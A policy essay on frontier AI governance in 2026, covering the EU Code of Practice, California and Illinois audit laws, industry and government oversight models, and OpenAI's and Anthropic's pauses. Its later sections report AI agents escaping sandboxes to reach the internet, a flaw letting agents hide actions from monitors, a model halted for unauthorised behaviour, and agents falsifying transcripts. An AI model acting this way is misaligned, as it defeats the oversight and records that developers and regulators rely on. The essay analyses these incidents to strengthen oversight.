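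1. The developer writes a framework for managing systemic risks. It approves the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model, and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It reassesses the framework at least once a year.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks and describes how each could lead to harm. One scenario for cyberattacks might be criminals taking over a treatment plant.
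3. It sets its acceptance criteria. A new risk tier might begin when the model can take over one simulated plant in ten.
4. It evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods, including open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
5. It applies safeguards, such as filtering the model's output or giving access only to vetted users. It also protects the model from theft. The expected attackers include a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.
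6. It goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.
7. It sends the AI Office a model report. This contains the reasons for accepting the risks, the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold, the relevant test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer normally updates the report every six months for its most capable models.

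The developer must also give enough outside evaluators free access to the model after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

These duties give the AI Office far more information than incident reports alone would, but they don't let it veto a model before release. The model report is due by the day the model goes on the market, and the AI Office can allow a developer acting in good faith another 15 business days if the developer sends an interim report. By the time officials have read the full report, people may have been using the model for weeks.

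The required risk estimate can also be vague, since a developer may describe the risk with a word such as "moderate" instead of giving a probability. The requirement to use state-of-the-art methods gives developers little guidance where experts disagree. Ziosi, who was one of the Code's vice-chairs, and colleagues describe a notable lack of stable scientific consensus on frontier AI. A developer can therefore choose a convenient method and still plausibly argue that it meets the standard.

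### If a developer's criteria are too lax

Suppose the developer decided that a model able to take over half of the simulated water plants was still acceptable. The AI Office could first ask for the documents behind that decision. If they were insufficient, it could run its own evaluation of the model, and then demand corrective steps or impose a fine, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

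The developer could not defend itself just by showing that it had followed the Code's procedure, because the AI Office could reply that the criteria didn't fulfil the Act's duty to mitigate systemic risks. But the AI Office would then have to show why the criteria were inadequate, with no official tolerance to compare them with. The two sides would argue about safety margins and test methods, on which the developer usually has more evidence. A published tolerance would put the AI Office in a much stronger position and let companies know in advance what they had to meet.

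### Who signed

By August 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, according to the European Commission. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Many of the others are smaller developers, and the safety chapter probably doesn't apply to them.

xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter and must show in some other way that it complies with the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. For xAI, at least, the safety commitments were evidently not the main obstacle to signing.

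Meta refused to sign the Code at all. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), it was concerned that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. But Meta has to meet the Act's requirements whether or not it signs, which weakens this objection. By staying out, it gives up some legal certainty but remains free to argue that the Act demands less than the Code does. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the signatories either.

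Signatories still have a special channel to the regulator through the Signatory Taskforce, which they set up to help them apply the Code consistently and which the AI Office chairs. This is sensible because companies need to know what vague terms mean in practice. But if the taskforce decides what "acceptable" or "appropriate" means, it will be doing some of the work that the drafters did in public, so the AI Office should publish the taskforce's interpretations.

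### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It also opened a channel for people inside AI companies to report problems anonymously, as Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes. The Code's chairs had asked for such a channel because they considered existing whistleblower protections too limited. Companies that build products on another company's model have a separate channel for complaints about its developer.

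The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The AI Office sent another to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined its informal talks about compliance.

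It is not entirely clear how binding these requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding in general, but says companies don't have to answer a "simple" request about an AI system, as opposed to a model. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, reports that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Either way, a company that replies with misleading information risks a fine.

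In September, after OpenAI's agents made news again, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier took a harder tone. He said, "It is high time for these providers to get their house in order", and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents.

The Commission was still reviewing replies in October. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, had answered questions about safety and security. Mondaq links that number to the requests about training data, so it is unclear how many developers had to explain their safety measures. An inquiry that month into hacking by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents went further than these requests. No public dispute over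 a developer's acceptance criteria had yet emerged, however.

Enforcement may also differ between models from the same company. Models on the market before August 2025 have a transitional period, so some rules may not apply to them yet. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. An order to stop using a system until its provider proves compliance could hurt a business more than a fine.

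### Whether the AI Office can check the answers

The chairs and vice-chairs called their own chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but they thought the AI Office needed more staff to implement it. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces with the text, they supported increasing the office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They wanted faster hiring and higher pay because the AI Office competes for experts with AI companies and Britain's AI Security Institute. They also warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking developments at the frontier of AI and working out what they meant for enforcement.

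The number of companies could also become a problem. The drafters assumed the systemic-risk duties would apply to only five to 15 providers, but they also cited estimates that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If the Commission doesn't change the threshold or set clear priorities, its staff could spend much of their time on models well behind the frontier.

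The Commission has begun to build its own capacity to assess AI models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported that it was working on secure environments for testing advanced models. Regnier told the Turkish magazine Ekonomist that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, already had access to most of the most advanced models and was testing them. A scientific panel of 60 experts also advises the Commission. These steps matter more than another round of drafting would, because the AI Office can't challenge a company's claim that a risk is acceptable with only the company's test results.

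The Code shows that rival developers will agree to follow a common procedure and to give a regulator their reasons for releasing a model. It has not yet produced a common limit on risk. That could happen if the AI Office rejects one company's criteria and applies the same standard to the others, but it is too early to tell whether the AI Office would do so or whether its decision would survive a court challenge.

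## What other arrangements could bring the two sides together?

Under the EU's Code, the regulator judges a developer mostly by the developer's own account of its risks. Four other arrangements give somebody outside the company a larger role:

- Private verifiers with a government licence test the models.
- An industry body writes binding rules under public supervision, as FINRA does for American brokerage firms.
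- A government institute tests models before release.
- Outside evaluators work inside the company.

The table compares these arrangements, with separate rows for three American versions of private verification. The row on the industry body describes how such a body would work if Congress created it.

| Arrangement | Who names the protected area | Who sets the risk tolerance | Who sees the evidence | Who can stop a developer |
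|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed verification, as California enacted it | The legislature, in other laws | The developer | The verifier and the developer | Nobody |
| Licensed verification, as California's advisers recommend it | The state | The state, through baseline standards | The verifier and state regulators | The state, in an emergency |
| Annual audits in Illinois | The legislature | The developer | The auditor and two state offices, with a public summary | Nobody, on the strength of the audit alone |
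| FINRA-style industry body | Congress | The body, with a public agency's approval | The body and the agency | The body or the agency |
| Government testing institute | The government, by choosing what to test | The developer | The institute and the developer | Only the developer |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless a law does | The developer | The evaluators | Only the developer |

### Licensed verification

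Under licensed verification, the government decides which outcomes it wants, such as safety or privacy, and licensed private experts check whether AI systems achieve them. In the water-system example, the government might decide how much help a model may give to criminals who want to take over a treatment plant. One verifier might test the model on simulated plants, while another hires professional hackers to use it. A model that failed would lose its certificate, and a verifier that certified dangerous models would lose its licence.

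The main argument for this design is speed. Academics and other experts who backed the idea in California argued that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies to regulate it well. A verifier can replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law.

California's version began in 2025 as SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney. Its sponsor was Fathom, an organisation that hoped to become a verifier itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes how the bill would have worked. Each prospective verifier would submit its own plan for measuring risk, and the state's attorney general would decide whether the plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk". The attorney general could reject a plan but not change it. Participation would be voluntary for developers, but certification would protect them from nearly all lawsuits over injuries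 and property damage, unless they had caused the harm intentionally.

The committee objected strongly to this protection. In its example, a company buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not hold the company or the developer liable. McNerney agreed to replace the protection with a presumption that the developer had taken due care, which an injured person could rebut with evidence.

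By July 2026 the bill had changed again. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the new version would have created a seven-member state commission to set two kinds of voluntary standard, one for compliance with state law and one to reward systems that went well beyond it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, infrastructure and every other field that uses AI.

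### What California enacted

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, along with AB 1405, a companion law on AI auditors. The final text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither the legal protection nor the commission. Instead, the state's Government Operations Agency will decide who qualifies as an "independent verification organization". The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards.

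Developers don't have to hire a verifier. If somebody sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit that follows the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the phrase's exact meaning unclear, but it resembles what the Consumer Attorneys of California wanted in 2025. They argued that a special defence was unnecessary because courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards.

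AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 2029, nobody in California may sell or carry out an audit of a company's compliance with state AI law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the official summary, lists the main conditions. Auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if their ties to it would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The state can remove auditors who break the rules from the registry.

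A verifier gives its audit report to the company it audited. It must also report to the state of California every year, but only on such things as its methods, funding and governance. The state's regulator might therefore know how a verifier tests models without learning that a model had failed.

The law keeps the proposal's licensing of verifiers but sets no safety outcomes for them to verify, and a developer that fails a test does not lose permission to operate. It may still be a useful start. Business groups opposing an earlier version of AB 1405 described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent". A state that later wants to make audits compulsory will need competent auditors, and these laws give it a way to identify them.

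### California's next step

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom moved their deadlines forward. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete its work on the registry by 1 December 2027. Newsom also asked for recommendations on stronger measures, including verifiers based inside developers' labs and a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, but the order didn't require companies to adopt either.

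The resulting report, published in November, is much closer to the original idea of licensed verification, and in some ways stricter. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for every AI company and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also cap the use of AI to build more capable AI, which would limit development as well as the finished product.

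UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes a proposal that would let officials order a developer to halt a model if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of it. The order would apply at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed.

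None of this was law at the start of December 2026. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin urges people to support the plan. He notes that legislators were due back on 7 December and that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had promised to follow through.

### Will verifiers be strict with the companies that pay them?

Developers usually choose and pay the people who check them. The Senate Judiciary Committee warned in 2025 of a race to the bottom, in which verifiers lower their standards to attract clients. This is a particular danger with the most advanced models, because so few companies build them that a verifier could lose much of its income by failing one company's model.

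Some evaluators acknowledge the problem. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Supporters of licensed verification reply that the state would also check the verifiers. Under SB 813, for example, a verifier may charge a developer the market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. A verifier can lose its designation over a conflict of interest, a failure to follow proper standards, or a false statement in a report.

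These rules would prevent a developer from openly buying a good result, but it could still hire a more lenient verifier the following year. The November report recommends that California consider assigning verifiers to developers itself, which would remove much of the incentive to be lenient. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange for a common pool to fund them. Either would help, but assignment seems more important, because even a publicly funded verifier might go easy on a developer that could replace it.

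### Compulsory audits in Illinois

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. They must give the auditor all the materials it reasonably needs.

The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explains any important departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must also describe its methods and any conflicts of interest. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency can read the full report, while the public gets a summary. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

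But the law has each developer write its own safety framework, so the audit largely checks whether the company keeps its own promises. That check is useful, because a company that promised to investigate every sandbox escape would have to show the auditor its investigations. But a developer could also pass by following a lax framework. Most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded also lacked a clear risk tolerance for an auditor to apply.

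A discussion draft of a federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published it in June 2026. Under the draft, licensed verifiers would examine each large developer twice a year and judge whether its framework was adequate and whether the company was following it. A federal centre would review the results, discipline bad verifiers, and refer problems to the US attorney general.

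### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took up the idea in September.

FINRA is private, but federal law makes its rules binding:

1. Nearly every firm that trades securities with the American public must join.
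2. FINRA drafts a rule and submits it to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the public regulator.
3. The SEC normally publishes the draft for comment. It approves the rule if it is consistent with federal securities law.
4. The rule then binds every member. FINRA inspects firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break it.
5. A firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

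Expulsion from FINRA is a serious threat because a firm generally can't deal with the public without being a member. The SEC can change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

An AI body could work in much the same way. Congress would name the protected areas in the law that created it. In the water-system example, engineers at the body might propose that developers add safeguards once a model can take over one simulated plant in ten. A public agency would ask for comments and then approve or reject the threshold. If approved, it would apply to all developers. The body could send inspectors to look at test results inside each company, and it could suspend a developer's right to release new models.

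Congress would have to pass a law to make this possible, because without one a developer that disliked a rule could leave. At the start of December 2026, the plan still had no legal force. Newsom had said in his September order that federal action was not coming, and Wiblin thought there weren't yet enough votes in Congress to overcome a presidential veto. The commitment that developers signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so it doesn't give the plan legal force. The Obernolte and Trahan draft relies on licensed verifiers to check compliance.

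The biggest weakness of an industry body is that companies would help write the rules they must follow, and critics fear that the body would become a cartel. Supporters can reply that a public agency would have to approve the rules, so nobody would have to trust the companies. The companies would also supply expertise and money that the government lacks.

This reply holds if the agency understands the rules well enough to reject bad ones. The SEC has decades of experience and thousands of staff, while an AI agency would probably start with far less of both. FINRA also has about 3,000 member firms, so it can expel one without endangering its budget. An AI body might have only a dozen large members and depend heavily on each.

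A law could reduce these risks by having the public agency set the risk tolerance and leaving the body to design the tests. A board with a majority of public members, like FINRA's, would also help.

### Government testing before release

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models themselves. In 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, the two institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the companies released them.

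Both institutes need the developer's consent for access, and neither can block a release. If testers at either institute find that a model can take over water plants, the institute can warn the company and other parts of the government. The company still decides how much risk is acceptable and whether to release the model.

Security agencies can share estimates of how many attacks people attempt, and how many succeed, more easily with a government testing institute than with a private tester. The institute can therefore help work out whether a model's skill would raise the risk above the tolerated level.

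However, a developer can control the test by limiting the institute's time and tools or choosing which version of the model it gets. The developer can also refuse access to its next model, so the institute has a reason to keep the developer happy even though it receives no fee.

One reply is that companies benefit from cooperating. Government experts can run tests on weapons that a company can't safely or legally run alone, and a voluntary arrangement can start without waiting for legislation. Ignoring a warning from these experts would also be risky. If a developer released the model anyway and somebody was hurt, the developer would struggle to persuade a court that it had taken reasonable care. However, the court would act only after the harm had occurred.

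Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making tests compulsory. In an essay from June 2026, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes, he compares advanced models to aircraft, which need certification before they can carry passengers. Qualified outsiders, either private organisations or government institutes, would test every model above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other three. If a model did not meet high safety standards, its release would be blocked or reversed. Developers could therefore no longer ignore the results, though the tests might change little.

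### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. NDTV Profit's *Reining In Silicon Valley?* describes the promise as giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

Such access could reveal problems that reports leave out. An outside evaluator at OpenAI, for example, might have seen the June alert that preceded the breach of Hugging Face and challenged the decision to continue the test. But access alone wouldn't have given the evaluator the authority to stop it.

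Access also doesn't settle whether evaluators are independent or what they may tell the public. Anthropic had addressed both questions in June, in a proposal for legislation that is separate from its September pledge. It would require developers of the most advanced models to work regularly with at least one qualified evaluator, on these terms:

- Independence: the evaluator has no financial interest in the developer, and the people who carry out the review have no major conflicts of interest.
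- Access: the evaluator can use the developer's most capable models, read its latest risk report without redactions, and expect reasonable answers to relevant questions.
- Publication: the evaluator publishes a review that says whether the report is rigorous, whether the redactions were appropriate, and whether it disagrees with the developer about the level of risk.

Evaluators would have to keep trade secrets and national security information confidential, but they could publish most of what else they wanted, including complaints about how the developer had treated them during the review. The strength of this right in practice would depend largely on who decides what counts as confidential, because a developer with that power could hide an embarrassing finding by calling it a trade secret.

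Under a voluntary pledge, evaluators have access only with the company's permission, so it can choose friendlier ones or end the arrangement. People who work beside a company's staff every day may also come to share its view of the risks.

Supporters can answer that evaluators must be inside a company to judge what happens there, and that their right to publish limits the danger. If a company expelled them after a bad finding, they could tell the public. Rotating them regularly would make them less likely to grow too close to the staff.

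A legal duty to host evaluators would protect them better than a pledge. Newsom's order asked California's agencies to study whether large developers should have to host designated verifiers in their labs for periodic audits. If the state required this and chose the verifiers itself, a company couldn't send them away for being too strict. The verifiers could also report directly to a regulator, which would not have to wait for the company to decide what to disclose.

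## What happens when a developer reaches a limit?

In the summer of 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI had already written down what it would do at that level.

### What OpenAI had promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

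- With the right tools, it can find previously unknown security flaws of every severity and build working attacks on them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention".
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it releases a model rated High. It promised to "halt further development" of a model rated Critical until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It feared that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

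This is a capability threshold, not a red line, because OpenAI may continue once it has written the standard and met it. Nobody outside the company has to approve either step. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, with or without the group's advice, and the board can reverse it.

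When OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025, it had not yet written the standard for Critical models. The detailed security controls are for High models. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

### Astra reaches the threshold

- 7 August 2026: OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it reached the night before. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company says it is pausing internal work on Astra that doesn't yet meet stricter security requirements.
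- 18 August: OpenAI says it has paused some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Its largest planned run remains on hold.
- 28 August: the large run restarts.
- 1 September: OpenAI concludes that Astra meets the Critical threshold, and that its safeguards are good enough for release.
- 3 September: the rollout begins, with the strongest cyber functions restricted.

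According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company based its conclusion on automated tests and expert assessments in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in well-defended software and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added monitors that can stop a task, and limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. Defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

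In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so the case for releasing it depends heavily on the other safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

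OpenAI did not stop all development, so it is debatable whether it kept its promise to halt. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that some training and testing of Astra already met the new security standards, while a significant number of other tasks stayed paused. OpenAI could reply that the promise applied only once it had established that Astra was Critical, and that by then it had the necessary safeguards. It could add that a complete halt would have stopped the tests that showed what Astra could do.

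Those are reasonable arguments, but outsiders have little to check them against. In August, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI described what safeguards for a Critical model must achieve, such as "robustly prevent" attackers from using it, but didn't say what would count as meeting those requirements, so readers can't tell how demanding a standard Astra passed.

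### What governments could do about Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI said it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra. Its 1 September announcement mentions outside testing of the safeguards but doesn't name any government agency or report any agency's findings.

No agency could have blocked the release in advance. The American and British testing institutes need a developer's consent even to see a model, and the EU's AI Office cannot veto a model before it goes on the market.

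Regulators may also be unable to enforce the promise to halt development. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's Code. It said that the Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. The risk procedures in the Frontier Governance Framework cover models OpenAI has released, but cover models it uses internally only in some cases. They may therefore not have covered Astra, which was still unreleased when the promise to halt mattered most.

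### The pledge that Anthropic rewrote

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before other leading developers had similar frameworks. Under the policy, if tests showed that a model was too dangerous, the company would not release it without sufficient safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes such policies as setting conditions for halting both development and release.

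Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the unconditional pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The case for this change resembles the argument about marginal risk, because rivals would carry on if a careful company stopped alone. Amodei made a related argument in a November essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

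The new condition is a problem because it releases Anthropic from the pledge when the race is closest. If three companies were level and all followed Anthropic's rule, none would have a significant lead, so none would have to pause, however dangerous their models were.

Critics had also complained about an earlier change. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections, but according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not published one part of what it had promised, a set of tests that would give early warning of ASL-4 capabilities.

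Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF but not in the main summary of revisions.

A company needs to be able to correct a policy it wrote before it understood the technology. But Anthropic alone decided that the old promise was a mistake and what would replace it, and the people who had relied on the promise had no say.

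### Four decisions to stop

Developers also stopped or delayed work in 2026 when no regulator had ordered them to.

| Decision | Stated limit behind it | Who decided | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses training in August | Partly the Critical cyber threshold | OpenAI | No outsider had to approve the restart |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | None; a model had reached the internet | OpenAI | Two evaluators reviewed internal systems but had not verified the fixes |
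| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | No published limit on unauthorised behaviour | OpenAI | No outsider had to approve the decision |
| Anthropic delays its next model | A higher standard that the company set itself | Anthropic | No regulator set or enforced the standard |

In August 2026, OpenAI attributed its concern to the breach of Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. The published threshold therefore only partly explained the company's concern.

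OpenAI also introduced a rule for when to pause work. If a monitor reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. During the Hugging Face evaluation, on-call staff saw an alert but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that continuing was safe. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

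On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October. It said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without the monitors noticing. That leaves open whether agents could get online by a harder route, or be noticed but not stopped in time.

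OpenAI has since cut the training environments off from the live internet, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had meanwhile reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified this. They were able to make the problems public, but did so three weeks after OpenAI had resumed training.

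On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1, the successor to Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no maximum rate of unauthorised behaviour, so outsiders can't tell how badly GPT-6.1 failed or how much it must improve.

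On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would start the first stage of training its next model in January instead of November. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. The company had raised the standards it required before training, moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

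Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied in January. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also postponed the general release of some frontier models until it can better detect and prevent misuse.

Anthropic thus delayed a model even though it had dropped its unconditional pledge to pause nine months earlier. The delay was also expensive. Anthropic had gone public only eleven days before, and Amodei called the setbacks in launching models "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Companies will evidently sometimes give up money for safety without being ordered to.

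But a company that stops voluntarily can resume whenever it wants. Amodei himself doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough, and wants legally enforceable standards across the industry.

### What a regulator would add

A regulator could set a trigger that the company can't rewrite. OpenAI's leaders can change the Preparedness Framework after a recommendation from a group they appoint. Some changes will be sensible, since the framework originated in 2023. A law could let developers propose a better test but keep the old one in force until the regulator accepts the change. Such a law would have mattered in August, when OpenAI was rewriting the framework while deciding whether its newest model had crossed one of the framework's thresholds.

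The law could also require developers to notify the regulator before a model reaches a limit. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra promptly, but by then it couldn't rule out that the model was Critical. Under its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, and a duty to notify could apply then too. In the water-system example, where the threshold is one simulated plant in ten, a developer might have to notify the regulator at one in twenty. Officials would then have time to arrange their own tests.

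The third addition would be a named authority that permits work to resume. During OpenAI's September pause, such an authority could have asked METR and Redwood to confirm the repairs before training restarted. Amodei's November legislative proposal would grant much of this power by letting regulators block training, internal use, or release if they found the risk unacceptable.

Amodei also proposes a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. A waiting period is easy to check because checking it requires only dates, not a judgement about risk. But it achieves little unless somebody uses the time to examine the model.

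One objection is that officials would take too long to decide whether training can restart. OpenAI found and fixed its problems in 11 days, and an understaffed agency might take months to review the same work. The law could set a deadline for the decision and let safety work continue in the meantime. It would also have to specify whether training could restart if officials missed the deadline. For a red line, training should stay paused by default, so the agency would need enough staff to decide on time.

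Requiring companies to get permission before they restart might make them stop less often. Anthropic could delay its model freely because it knew it could end the delay without permission. Regulators should therefore require permission only after a developer reaches a limit set in law or has a specified kind of incident, such as a model escaping its sandbox. Companies that paused voluntarily could still decide when to restart.

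### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed a different check in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

Before the incidents of 2026, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use safety cases to judge whether a system is acceptably safe to deploy. OpenAI's proposal applies this judgment earlier, while the model is still learning and may not have finished its safety training.

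To illustrate, a developer might claim that a training run won't let a model attack outside systems. It could divide this into smaller claims and give evidence for each:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model has no route to the internet | Agents fail to break out during a long, well-funded attack on the sandbox |
| Monitors would notice an attempt | They catch nearly all the attempts that testers stage |
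| Staff could stop the run in time | Timed drills |

The escape on 20 September would have disproved the first claim. The developer would have had to stop the run and fix the argument before resuming. Without a written case, staff could more easily treat the escape as an isolated fault and let the run continue.

OpenAI's guidelines include some of the necessary evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several measures:

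- Developers stop rewarding models for cheating on training tasks.
- Automated graders can't see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training doesn't teach the model to hide what it is thinking.
- Developers track how often a model recognises that somebody is testing it, and set levels that block further progress.
- They keep records of agents' activity that nobody can alter.
- Alerts can pause a run automatically.

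Unalterable records would have helped after the Hugging Face breach, since some of the agents falsified their transcripts.

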